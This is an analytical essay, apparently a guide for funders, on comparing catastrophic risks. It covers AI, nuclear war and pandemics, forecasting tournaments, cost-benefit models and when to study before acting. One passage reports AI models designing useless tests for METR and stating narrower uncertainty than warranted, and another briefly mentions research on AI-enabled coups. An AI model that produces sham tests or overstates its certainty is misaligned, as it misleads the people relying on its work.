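*Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 volume that Bostrom co-edited, mostly treats each danger in its own chapter, so it is more useful for learning about one danger than for ranking several. Its editors put the threshold for a global catastrophe somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $1 billion and $1 trillion of damage. Later forecasters have usually defined it as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Covid-19 would qualify under the first definition but not the second. Readers need to check that two probabilities of "global catastrophe" use the same definition before comparing them.

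Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years. The estimates are 10% for AI, 3.3% for engineered pandemics, and 0.1% each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord's total, including unforeseen dangers, is 1 in 6. These are personal judgements informed by the evidence. For AI, he multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20% chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe.

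Ord's figure for nuclear war looks low because it counts only wars that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He has put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the century at about 5%, so he must think that only about one such war in fifty would do this.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, collected estimates from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with people from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments.

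The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so for the long-run questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what the superforecasters and experts will say. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

The table gives the tournament's median forecasts for 2100. "Catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. Each row's experts specialize in that danger. Ord's estimates run to 2120 and also cover permanent collapse and other lasting losses.

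| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Existential catastrophe, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

The rows don't add up to the totals, partly because the organisers asked about the risk from all causes combined as a separate question. The experts' median forecast was 20% for a catastrophe from any cause and 12% for one from AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

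Superforecasters thought natural pathogens slightly more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe (1% against 0.8%), but much less likely to cause extinction. They put the chance of extinction from other natural causes, such as asteroids, at 0.0043%. The pathogen figures come from a single survey after the tournament, because the funders worried about information hazards (harm from spreading true information).

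On the superforecasters' numbers, nuclear war is almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is five times as likely to cause extinction. Which is the greater existential risk depends on whether the survivors would recover. Write *r* for the chance that a catastrophe short of extinction leads to permanent collapse, and suppose it is the same for both dangers. The existential risks, in percent, are then:

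- nuclear war: 0.074 + (3.93 × *r*)
- AI: 0.38 + (1.75 × *r*)

The two existential risks are equal when *r* is 14%, and nuclear war is the greater one when *r* is higher. Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath of catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the field. They criticise Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, because it assumes that the remaining 1% would soon rebuild. A funder choosing between AI and nuclear war might learn more from research on recovery than from another survey of probabilities.

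The ranking also depends on how far ahead the forecasts look. For the period to 2030, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe, and nuclear extinction ten times as likely as extinction from AI. In their forecasts for 2050, AI was the greater extinction risk.

All these forecasts predate ChatGPT. Hadshar, who analysed the AI results with the institute, reports a follow-up survey that asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI can cheaply replace human labour. The superforecasters who replied had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. On the new assumption they put extinction at 1%, though the question didn't require AI to be the cause. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. Someone with short timelines would therefore need to adjust the figures in the table before using them.

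### Whose numbers to trust

The expert sample was small, with 32 specialists in AI and a dozen each in nuclear and biological risks. It also drew heavily on the effective altruism community. About 42% of the experts had attended a community meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

People who did best at reciprocal scoring tended to be less worried. The median probability given for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. But superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. They are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so Hadshar notes that their scores may not reflect generally better judgement.

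Karger and colleagues found that people who argued strongly that AI was dangerous made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. This fits the explanation that people look for confirming evidence when their forecasts can't soon be proved wrong. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the more and less worried participants were about equally accurate on the questions that have since resolved, and that accuracy had no clear relationship with views on long-run risk.

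Participants disagreed less about spending than about probabilities. The organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share of the $10,000 and of the researchers' time. AI came second only when superforecasters divided the $50 billion after the tournament and gave more to nuclear war. They may have thought that work on nuclear war needed more money in total but that work on AI was underfunded at the time.

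### The survey of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates from its standing panel, which answered in May and June 2026. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance with slow progress and a 10% chance with rapid progress that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, again meaning that a tenth of humanity dies.

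With rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. These approximate figures suggest that experts expect the speed of AI progress to greatly affect the risk from AI but hardly affect other risks.

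The panel answered questions about AI and about all causes combined, so the survey doesn't help a funder compare pandemics with nuclear war. Some forecasters doubted that AI could be separated from other risks, since it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. If a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, an analyst has to decide whether to count the deaths under AI or pandemics. A better vaccine would save lives either way, so an analyst who credits vaccines only with reducing "pandemic risk" may undervalue them.

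### What each method can support

Simon Beard and colleagues reviewed the methods for estimating such risks in 2020 and concluded that none was best for every purpose. The historical record works well for estimating how often natural events occur, but less well for estimating how many people they would kill. Baum and Barrett describe a detailed study of asteroids that accounted for their size, speed, density and angle of impact. It found that most of the risk of an impact above 200 megatons came from asteroids between 300 metres and one kilometre across, which earlier studies had thought too small. Nobody knows how such an impact would affect civilisation.

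The record is also biased, because if everyone had died, nobody would be here to study it. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the ages of planets. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* reports their upper limit on the total natural extinction risk as about one in a billion per year. The same paper gives estimates for asteroids and comets alone of up to one in 100 million. These figures can't both be right, because the risk from asteroids and comets can't exceed the total, but even the higher one is tiny compared with the tournament's estimates of human-made risks.

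Physical theory can sometimes almost rule out a disaster. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists suspected that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely. This method requires a good understanding of the mechanism, which we don't have for superintelligence.

For AI, analysts therefore depend on surveys and on pathway models, whose totals are uncertain. Surveys can cover any danger, but they measure opinion, and people's opinions about tiny probabilities are unstable. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. It is unclear how much of this effect would remain among experts and superforecasters.

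### Assessing risks and remedies together

Baum and Barrett want analysts to carry out an "integrated assessment", a single study of all the risks and all the actions that might reduce them. They judge each action by Barrett's measure, the reduction in the probability of global catastrophe per dollar. A funder with a fixed budget then has to find the best combination of actions, which mathematicians call a knapsack problem. Choosing the most cost-effective action first doesn't always solve it. In an invented example, a funder has $100 million. One project costs $60 million and removes 9 units of risk, and two others cost $50 million each and remove 7 units each. The first removes the most risk per dollar, but funding it leaves too little money for either of the others. Funding the other two instead would remove 14 units.

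Actions also interact, so Baum and Barrett recommend evaluating them in sets. For example, clean energy reduces several environmental risks, and a treaty on dangerous technologies could cover both AI and biotechnology.

Martin and Pindyck's case for considering catastrophes together, in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), applies even to unrelated dangers if they are large enough. Suppose that society would give up at most a share *w* of its consumption for ever to avert a catastrophe, and that averting it would actually cost a share *c*. In a simple version of their model, where an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone half as rich, we define:

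- Benefit: B = *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)
- Cost: K = *c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

Society should avert the set of catastrophes with the highest score. A set's score is (1 + the sum of the benefits) divided by the product of (1 + K) for each catastrophe in the set, so averting none gives a score of 1.

In an invented example, society would pay up to 50% of its consumption to avert catastrophe X, and averting it would cost 20%. Society would pay up to 20% to avert catastrophe Y, and averting it would cost 15%.

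| Avert | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X only | 2 ÷ 1.25 | 1.60 |
| Y only | 1.25 ÷ 1.176 | 1.06 |
| Both | 2.25 ÷ (1.25 × 1.176) | 1.53 |

Averting one catastrophe, Y, can pass a cost-benefit test by itself but fail it once society has decided to avert another, X. A second disaster hurts more if the first has already made people poor, so averting X reduces the benefit of averting Y. An agency responsible only for Y would miss this. The simple model treats catastrophes as lasting losses of income, so it suits a severe pandemic better than extinction.

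### Costs and benefits in money

Recent studies have tried to estimate the monetary benefits of reducing catastrophic risks so that governments can compare them with other spending. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites Graham and colleagues (2025), who estimate that the risk of pandemics costs Australia about $4.45 billion and the risk of nuclear war about $3.58 billion. The underlying probabilities are far too uncertain for this 24% gap to decide a budget. The paper itself models all human-made catastrophic risks together and finds substantial benefits from halving them over the next century. The main version of its model gives future lives the same weight as present ones, and the benefits shrink as the discount rate rises.

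The argument may not depend on future generations. Shulman and Thornley (2025) defend greater government spending using standard cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a programme would cost the US $10 billion and remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI this century. We can estimate its benefit by using the tournament's figures for that risk, counting 340 million Americans, and valuing each life at $14.2 million, as a US road safety agency does.

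| Extinction risk from AI | Source | Expected American lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Experts | 102,000 | $1.4 trillion |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters | 13,000 | $183 billion |
| 0.088% | Top fifth of superforecasters | 3,000 | $42 billion |

The programme is worth its cost in every row, even though the probabilities differ by a factor of 34. Discounting the benefits at 3% a year for 50 years would divide them by about 4.4, which would reduce only the last row's benefits to roughly the programme's cost. But the assumption that the programme would remove a hundredth of the risk is a guess, and no forecasting tournament has measured it. If the programme would remove only a ten-thousandth, it would be worth its cost only on the experts' figure.

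### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the field's definitions of existential risk contain moral assumptions that most people don't share. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". Its adherents value the development of humans into more advanced beings, want as much total well-being as possible, and give great weight to the far future. On Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put this in the same category as extinction.

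These assumptions can affect policy. Someone who regards technological stagnation as a catastrophe will see a ban on advanced AI as dangerous, while others may see it as the obvious precaution. Cremer and Kemp point out that *The Precipice* ranks AI as the greatest risk but recommends making it safe through research rather than delaying or stopping its development.

They also consider the line between existential and other global catastrophes arbitrary, because nobody can predict which disasters would permanently change humanity's course. They think that asking whether a danger could kill everyone favours speculative risks such as AI over better-understood ones such as climate change, because it is easier to imagine a complete route to extinction when there is little data to contradict it.

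Researchers who study climate change and natural disasters break risk down into the hazard itself, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what harm the response might do. For example, if people were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere and a nuclear war stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly. An analyst who estimated each hazard separately would miss this combination and might not see the spraying as a catastrophic risk.

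Responses to catastrophic risks can also be dangerous. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, after controlling for the size and severity of the disaster. They worry that leaders could use the threat of extinction to justify extreme powers.

Some of these objections are weaker against the newer comparisons. The tournament's definitions count deaths and survivors, so forecasters can use them without a theory of humanity's potential. The $10 billion programme passed its test on most assumptions without counting anyone born later. Baum and Barrett had also called for studying whole systems of risk, and for more work on resilience, several years earlier. Cremer and Kemp themselves recommend separating the study of how likely catastrophes are from the ethics of how bad they would be, and the tournament largely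 does this.

Their objection to expected value is harder to answer, because expected-value estimates are least reliable when probabilities are tiny and poorly known. But a foundation that refuses to estimate probabilities still has to divide its money, and any division favours some dangers over others. Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility threshold for speculative dangers and public deliberation about which risks to accept. Those proposals would change who decides and which dangers they consider, but someone would still have to judge how much weight to give each danger.

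### Which number decides the choice

The estimates differ widely in size, but a funder choosing between two dangers mostly needs the ratio between the two risks. The table shows each source's estimate for AI divided by its estimate for another danger. The estimates are for extinction, except Ord's, which are for existential catastrophe.

| Source | AI ÷ nuclear war | AI ÷ engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
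| Superforecasters | 5 | 38 |
| Experts | 5 | 3 |
| Ord | 100 | 3 |

Superforecasters and experts disagree about the level of both AI and nuclear risk by a factor of seven or eight, but they almost agree on the ratio between the two risks. Suppose a grant would remove either a given share of AI risk or three times that share of nuclear risk. AI work would then be the better choice on all three sources' estimates, so their long dispute over the absolute level of AI risk wouldn't affect the decision.

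The choice between AI and pandemics is less settled. If a grant for pandemic work would remove ten times as large a share of pandemic risk as a grant for AI work would remove of AI risk, a funder who accepts the experts' or Ord's estimates should fund pandemic work. A funder who accepts the superforecasters' estimates should fund AI, even though their estimate for AI is the lowest. The estimates vary more for engineered pathogens (0.01% to 3.3%, a factor of 330) than for AI (0.38% to 10%, a factor of 26). The most useful questions for a funder making this choice are therefore whether an engineered disease could kill almost everyone and how much of that risk a grant could remove.

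## Dividing money and time between analysis and action

A funder who can't decide between AI and pandemics could spend a year finding out whether an engineered disease could kill almost everyone, or could make a grant now. The study takes money, and if the grant has to wait for it, the work the grant would fund is delayed too. Sometimes the delay would do so much harm that the funder should act on a best guess, however good the study would be.

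### The S-curve model

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson think strategy research is most useful when people agree on a goal, are unlikely to change it on reflection, and don't yet know how to reach it. To know how, they would need to know who the relevant actors are, what those actors could do and what would probably follow. They would also need good plans, a way to rank them, and reason to believe they hadn't missed anything important. In 2019 the three researchers judged that their field had only a basic understanding of each of these.

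They propose that the total value of research at each level (values, strategy and tactics) follows an S-curve as work accumulates. Progress is slow at first because researchers who are unsure of their values pick strategy questions that turn out not to matter, and because they have to separate the early questions from one another and define terms. Progress then speeds up, because clearer values rule out irrelevant questions and each good study suggests several more. It slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. By then, the next dollar does more good at the level below.

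From this they derive the rule to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". In the $20 million example, the funder should choose between programmes A and B before studying how best to run A, because the second study is useless if the funder switches to B. The rule applies only to the next dollar spent. Rozendal and colleagues would keep some moral philosophers working on values, since that is what those philosophers are good at, and would also put some money into tactics and even action, because trying things can answer strategic questions.

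The model contains no numbers, but a standard S-curve, the logistic, helps to show what it implies. Write V for the share of a level's total value that researchers have already found. The yield of the next unit of effort is then proportional to V × (1 − V):

- 10% found: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- 50% found: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- 90% found: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

Slow progress could therefore mean that a field has barely started or nearly finished. A funder who has seen few results in five years can't tell from that alone whether to keep funding the field or stop. Rozendal and colleagues thought strategy research had yet to produce most of its value, while Max Daniel, the commenter who invited them to prove him wrong, thought it had already found most of what it could.

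### Daniel's objections

Daniel was among the critics who thought the levels should inform each other more. He and Kristoffersson disagreed mainly about how much data and tactical detail strategy research needs, and Daniel wanted more.

They disagreed more about who can do the work. Daniel was enthusiastic about anything that immediately helped Open Philanthropy allocate its money. He was pessimistic about outside researchers studying in the abstract how to divide resources between existential risks, because he thought the remaining questions were either intractable or required close knowledge of a particular organisation. He expected useful strategic thinking to look more like executives debating in a meeting than like Newton working out his mechanics. Kristoffersson conceded that outsiders could easily waste their time on the abstract question, but defended work on narrower parts of it.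 Rozendal pointed out that companies can use their profits to judge and adjust their strategies, which organisations working on existential risk can't do. He added that his next project was on almost exactly the question Daniel had dismissed, and that he hoped to convince him.

Daniel proposed informing research instead. His suggestions included fuller data on AI spending and results, a list of AI milestones for forecasters, and interviews with US officials about how they understand AI. He thought he could name 10 to 100 such projects that he would pay for. Much of what funders can now use to think about AI timelines is work of this type, including METR's measurements and the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys.

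Rozendal and colleagues had also warned that dealing with the outside world before having a strategy could backfire, for example if someone approached the wrong policymakers. Daniel answered that people can learn how a government works by interviewing its staff or taking a job there, without recommending anything. Rozendal agreed, and said the warning should have covered only attempts to change things. A funder can therefore pay for such fact-finding before it has a strategy.

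### What researchers have found since 2019

Daniel's most serious objection was that researchers had nearly run out of crucial considerations they could find. This is a prediction, and both sides treated it as one. Kristoffersson hoped to deliver results within a few years but warned that foundational work can take time.

Daniel gathered some early evidence himself in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy* (Daniel, 2020). He asked for ideas first found since 2015 that were as important as, say, the realisation that human-made extinction risks exceed natural ones. Tobias Baumann answered that there were none, but that there had been many smaller insights and refinements, including a much wider range of views about AI. Several ideas that others suggested turned out to predate 2015. For instance, Robin Hanson's book on an economy of brain emulations expanded on ideas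 he had published in 1994.

Daniel mostly agreed, but conceded that his standard might be unreasonable, because in any field someone can usually find an earlier version of a new idea. Another contributor suggested instead that a poor yield could be because people in this field probably had less training and experience than researchers elsewhere. If so, better-trained researchers might still discover a lot.

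Since 2020, there has been more evidence that strategic research influences people than that it produces discoveries. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, credits such work with getting the welfare of AI systems onto Anthropic's agenda and helping widen the range of AI risks people work on, which now includes engineered pandemics and the gradual loss of human influence. *Research on how to navigate the transition*, a funding appeal from Forethought, a non-profit that studies these questions, reports that the non-profit's research fed into AI companies' plans, helped bring about a venture capital fund and shaped 80,000 Hours' list of top problems.

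These two sources are not independent, since 80,000 Hours names Forethought as the clearest example of an organisation in the field. Influential research can also be wrong. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968). After it was published, several governments adopted harmful population policies out of fears that proved wildly exaggerated.

It is also unclear how many of these ideas are new. Forethought is known for its work on how a small group might use AI to stage a coup, but Carlsmith's 2021 report had already mentioned people using AI to take power, and had set the possibility aside. Forethought seems to have made a known idea detailed enough to act on. A commenter on the 2019 post had heard that a fair amount of AI strategy work circulates only in private documents, so the public record may understate what researchers have found. As far as outsiders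 can tell, though, Daniel's prediction about large new considerations has held up fairly well.

Analysis may still be worth funding. By 2020 Daniel preferred ten thorough studies of narrow questions to ten shallow attempts at a big question, even if eight of the ten were useless, because other people could build on the remaining two. A funder who agrees should expect a typical study to help them choose between known options, and should be sceptical of a proposal whose value depends on finding a new option.

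### The cost of waiting

In the $20 million example, a study with 70% accuracy raised the expected cut in risk from 0.052 to 0.0604 points. Suppose the study takes a year and the funder holds back the whole grant until it is finished. If waiting destroys a share *d* of the grant's effect, then waiting is better than acting now only if:

(1 − *d*) × 0.0604 > 0.052

So the delay has to reduce the effect by less than about 14%, even if the study is free. That limit falls to about 9% if the study costs $1 million, and to about 4% if it costs $2 million.

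How much a year's delay matters depends on how much time is left. Suppose a programme does good at a steady rate until advanced AI arrives and none after that. If N years remain, delaying the programme by a year loses 1/N of the good it could have done.

| Advanced AI arrives in | Effect lost by waiting a year | Longest free study worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 3 months |
| 5 years | 20% | 8 months |
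| 10 years | 10% | 17 months |
| 25 years | 4% | 3.5 years |

In this example, a study that costs nothing can take up to about a seventh of the remaining time. A better study could take longer.

A funder who doesn't know when AI will arrive has to average over the possibilities. If it is equally likely to arrive in 3 years or in 15, waiting a year cuts the expected years of work from 9 to 8. That 11% loss is small enough that a free study is barely worth waiting for. But if a year of work is worth twice as much in the three-year case, the loss is slightly over 14%, and the funder should act now.

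Sometimes other people set the deadline for analysis. Rozendal and colleagues mention governments that are about to adopt premature AI policies, which would be hard to reverse. They accept that in such cases it may be best to step in with insufficient information and try to limit the damage. Analysis meant to inform a vote on a bill has to be finished before the vote, even if advanced AI is decades away.

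The funder may not have to wait for the study. Suppose programmes A and B both spend their money evenly over four years and switching between them costs nothing. The funder can start A now, commission the study, and move the remaining three-quarters of the money to B after a year if the result favours it. The expected payoff is (0.25 × 0.052) + (0.75 × 0.0604) = 0.0583 points. This beats waiting if a year's delay would reduce the effect by more than about 3.5%. The study is then worth up to 11% of the budget, or $2.2 million, compared with 14% if the answer were available immediately.

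Acting during the study works badly if the first year's spending is hard to undo, or if the funder isn't sure whether A does good or harm. In the second case, a year of A might be worse than a year of nothing, and waiting sacrifices much less value than the table suggests.

### Faster AI progress and AI assistants

Rozendal and colleagues recognised in 2019 that the sooner a dangerous event is likely to happen, the stronger the case for acting on a best guess. They were reluctant to assume that AI would arrive soon. They thought hasty actions, such as raising the alarm without nuance, were often damaging in the long run, and many promising strategies take years to work.

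Their position is harder to defend in late 2026. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast of an automated coder in 2028, and expects advanced AI to follow quickly, is close to the case in the top row of the table and can justify delaying a grant for a few months at most. Someone who gives more weight to the expert panel's much later dates can still justify waiting a year.

Fast progress also makes results go out of date. Suppose the study is 70% accurate when it is finished, but events have reduced this to 60% by the time the funder spends the money. The expected payoff falls to 0.0552 points, and waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the grant's effect by less than 6%.

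But old plans also go out of date. One endorser quoted on Forethought's website values the group partly because it can notice when priorities have shifted. A funder can partly guard against this at low cost by reviewing the main assumptions every few months instead of commissioning one large study.

Another option is to postpone the analysis. According to 80,000 Hours, later researchers will have better information about AI and may have AI tools to help with the hardest reasoning. But 80,000 Hours thinks it's unwise to count on automating this research soon, because AI's abilities are so uneven and nobody knows when it will be too late to act on each risk.

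AI assistants could already make studies faster and cheaper, and the time saved matters more than the money. Suppose advanced AI is three years away and the study would delay the whole grant. Acting now is then worth 0.052 points.

| Study | Accuracy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, $1 million | 70% | 0.038 |
| 12 months, $300,000 | 70% | 0.040 |
| 4 months, $1 million | 70% | 0.051 |
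| 4 months, $300,000 | 70% | 0.053 |
| 4 months, $300,000 | 65% | 0.051 |

Making the study cheaper hardly helps if it still takes a year. A study that is both faster and cheaper is slightly better than acting now, but not if its accuracy drops by five percentage points.

The quality of strategic research may well slip if AI does it, given that AI models designed useless tests for METR and expressed narrower uncertainty when they stood in for cybersecurity experts. A strategic study depends on choosing a good question and being honest about uncertainty, so people should probably keep doing those parts themselves. Searching the literature and checking calculations are safer to hand over to AI. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a journal's special issue on business strategy, also discusses how people and AI could divide tasks and the authority to make decisions.

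AI assistants can't make a board meet sooner or shorten a six-month measurement. A funder estimating how much time the assistants would save should first check how much of the year was desk work.

### Ranking three projects

A funder who has decided to pay for some analysis still has to choose between proposals. A full calculation for each would take too long, but a rough score needs only five guesses:

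Score = money at stake × chance of changing the choice × gain if it changes × chance of use ÷ cost

The gain is the extra good the money would do after the change, as a share of the good it would have done otherwise. The chance of use is the chance that the people who control the money act on the result. All the figures here are invented.

| Project | Money at stake | Chance of changing the choice | Gain | Chance of use | Expected gain | Cost | Score |
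|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of AI with other risks | $50m | 10% | 40% | 50% | $1.0m | $0.3m | 3.3 |
| Brain emulation roadmap | $5m | 40% | 60% | 70% | $0.84m | $0.4m | 2.1 |
| AI pathway model | $20m | 25% | 40% | 50% | $1.0m | $0.5m | 2.0 |

A score of 3.3 means that a dollar spent on the comparison should do as much good as another $3.30 of grants. If a project scores below 1, the funder should add the money to the grants instead.

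The comparison ranks first even though it has a 90% chance of leaving the choice unchanged, because so much money depends on it. If we halve its chance of being used to 25%, its score falls to 1.7 and it ranks last. It stays first as long as that chance is above about 32%. The funder can estimate the chance better before paying anything, by asking whoever controls the $50 million which findings would make them move it.

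The 10% figure matters just as much and is much harder to check. Few people could confidently say it should be 10% rather than 5%, and 5% would also put the comparison last. All three projects score well above 1, so the funder can be more confident that each is worth funding than that the ranking is right.

The ranking also assumes that the grants don't have to wait for the analyses. The comparison's expected gain of $1 million is 2% of the $50 million at stake, so a delay that reduced the grants' effect by 2% would cancel it. If advanced AI is ten years away and the grants would do good at a steady rate until then, that delay is less than two and a half months. By the same calculation, the limit is six months for the pathway model's $20 million and about 20 months for the roadmap's $5 million. A study that is unlikely to change a large budget is therefore worth funding only if the grants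 can continue in the meantime.

### The people who do the work

A project's score can depend on who does it. If Daniel was right about outside researchers, there might be a 25% chance that a funder would use an independent team's comparison, and a 50% chance that it would use one by its own staff. The comparison would then score lowest of the three projects for the independent team and highest for the staff.

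Researchers' skills also matter. A neuroscientist who could write an excellent roadmap may have nothing to add to a pathway model, so moving them to a higher-scoring project could waste their time. Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, advised people entering AI governance to get a feel for the research landscape rather than search for the single most important problem. Rozendal guessed that this was because newcomers find out sooner whether they are good at the work if they start with anything useful. This is good advice for an individual when easy questions are plentiful, but it doesn't help a funder choose between three finished proposals.

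A funder who pays only for individual projects also relies on others to build the teams that do them and keep those teams together. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million to expand its work and extend its funding from December 2026 to June 2027. According to 80,000 Hours, probably only dozens of people do dedicated research of this kind on AI, and people who work alone usually get less feedback and have fewer ways to influence anyone. Funding a whole group also pays for answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, which the score can't measure because it starts from a known decision.

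### Overlapping projects

Funding one project can change the value of another. Suppose half of the pathway model's expected gain comes from its estimate of the total risk from AI, and the comparison would supply an equally good estimate. Once the funder has paid for the comparison, the pathway model adds only $0.5 million and its score falls from 2.0 to 1.0.

One project can also reduce the cost of another. With $700,000 to spend, a funder following the ranking would buy the comparison and the roadmap, for an expected gain of $1.84 million. But suppose the two AI projects don't duplicate each other, and the pathway model would save the comparison's analysts $150,000 of work. Those two projects would cost $650,000 together, for an expected gain of $2 million. A funder should therefore score the most plausible pairs as well as the individual projects.

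### Rare successes

Rozendal and colleagues recommend "hits-based giving" for strategy research, accepting that most projects will fail because a few successes may be valuable enough to justify funding them all. Suppose that a $500,000 study has a 1% chance of showing that a $200 million programme is as harmful as people thought it was beneficial. Moving the money to a programme that works as intended would then be a gain of 200%. If there is a 50% chance that the finding would be used, the study scores 4.0, more than any project in the table.

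A funder who bought 20 such studies for $10 million would have a 90% chance of changing nothing. If nothing changed, they would find it hard to tell whether they had been unlucky or the real chance of success was much lower than 1%. The study is worth its cost only if that chance is above 0.25%, and nobody can estimate such small chances reliably. If researchers have already found most of the discoverable errors of this kind, as Daniel believed, the chance may well be below 0.25%.

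One commenter on the 2019 post argued that richer funders should take more of these gambles. He suggested that a foundation that gives away $500 million or more a year should occasionally put a million dollars into an idea that most people consider crazy. It can afford the failures, but it still needs a reason to think that each idea has a realistic chance of success. A small donor who would be discouraged by ten failures in a row should probably stick to the projects in the table.

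### Stopping early

Funders can raise a project's score by paying for it in stages. Suppose the pathway model's first $100,000 buys a simple version, and half the time it shows that no plausible result would change the choice. The funder stops in those cases, so the expected cost is $100,000 + (0.5 × $400,000) = $300,000. If the funder never stops a study that would have been useful, the score rises from 2.0 to 3.3. If the funder wrongly stops a fifth of the useful studies, the score still rises to 2.7.

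Rozendal and colleagues describe strategy research as self-correcting because it includes asking whether to continue. But the researchers' salaries may depend on the answer, so the funder should set the conditions for stopping before work begins. Three reasons to stop the research are that the decision it was meant to inform has already been made elsewhere, that no result it could still produce would change that decision, and that the expected benefit of the next stage doesn't justify the expense and delay.

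The funder should also decide in advance what to do if the answer is still changing at the deadline, the way Bostrom's answer about nanotechnology changed each time he added a step to his argument. A sensible default is to choose the option that is easiest to reverse, and to pay for more analysis only if someone can say what evidence it would add.

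## Deciding what to publish and getting the results used

A funder can choose the right study, stop it at the right time and still find that nobody acts on the answer. In 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that atomic bombs might not be very hard for the US to build. They sent a report to the American committee on uranium, whose chairman didn't share it. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the AI researcher Katja Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) that an emissary came from Britain to find out what had happened to the report, and persuaded several senior science administrators of its conclusions in person. One of them, Vannevar Bush, took control of the research and turned it into a programme to make bombs.

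Two years earlier, in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein had sent a more famous warning directly to President Roosevelt, who set up the uranium committee with a very modest task. Wellerstein doubts that their letter had much effect on when the US got the bomb. Bush mattered more because he had both the power and the will to start a large programme.

### Analysis that nobody commissioned

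Decision-makers commission many risk analyses themselves. Baum (2019) points out in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* that these analyses at least have a clear path to the decision, though the findings may get little weight. Work on global catastrophe usually starts with an analyst who cares about the subject, as Baum says his own does, so it has no built-in audience.

The people who could use this research often have other duties. Government agencies mostly deal with local, near-term and fairly likely dangers, so an official who worries about global catastrophe may have no authority to act on that concern. Some decision-makers have to choose before anyone could finish a study, and others can't pay for one or don't want one.

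Researchers also have little time to talk to officials because universities and funders reward them for publishing. Writing for GCRI, Baum admits that he has often spent too much time on analysis and too little on engaging decision-makers, partly because much of the institute's funding was strictly for research. A funder who wants people to use a study should therefore also pay the researchers to engage decision-makers after they finish it.

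Rozendal and colleagues consider the possibility that people already know enough to act but that few are willing and able to do so. In that case, money for more analysis would do more good if it were spent on lobbying or on increasing the influence of people who are likely to decide well.

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis take a stricter view in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, their study of how Szilard and other scientists failed to influence the use of the bomb on Japan and its later spread. One reviewer accepts a weak version of their thesis, that anyone who wants influence needs a good model of the institutions involved, but is less sure of the strong version, that only the decision-maker can reliably affect a decision. Bush's conversion is some evidence against the strong version, since the emissary had no authority over American research.

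### Finding the reader first

Baum describes two ways to find an audience. The direct way is to explain why global catastrophes matter, which is sometimes enough to interest people. The indirect way is to look for measures that reduce the risk and also serve a goal the decision-maker already has. For example, a company that doubts AI could cause extinction may still want to know how thieves could steal its models, because the models are valuable.

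Suppose the funder with $20 million is a foundation whose board meets on 1 December to choose between programmes A and B. Before starting the takeoff study, the analyst should find out who writes the board's papers and when they are due, because a study that arrives in January will be too late for the board to use.

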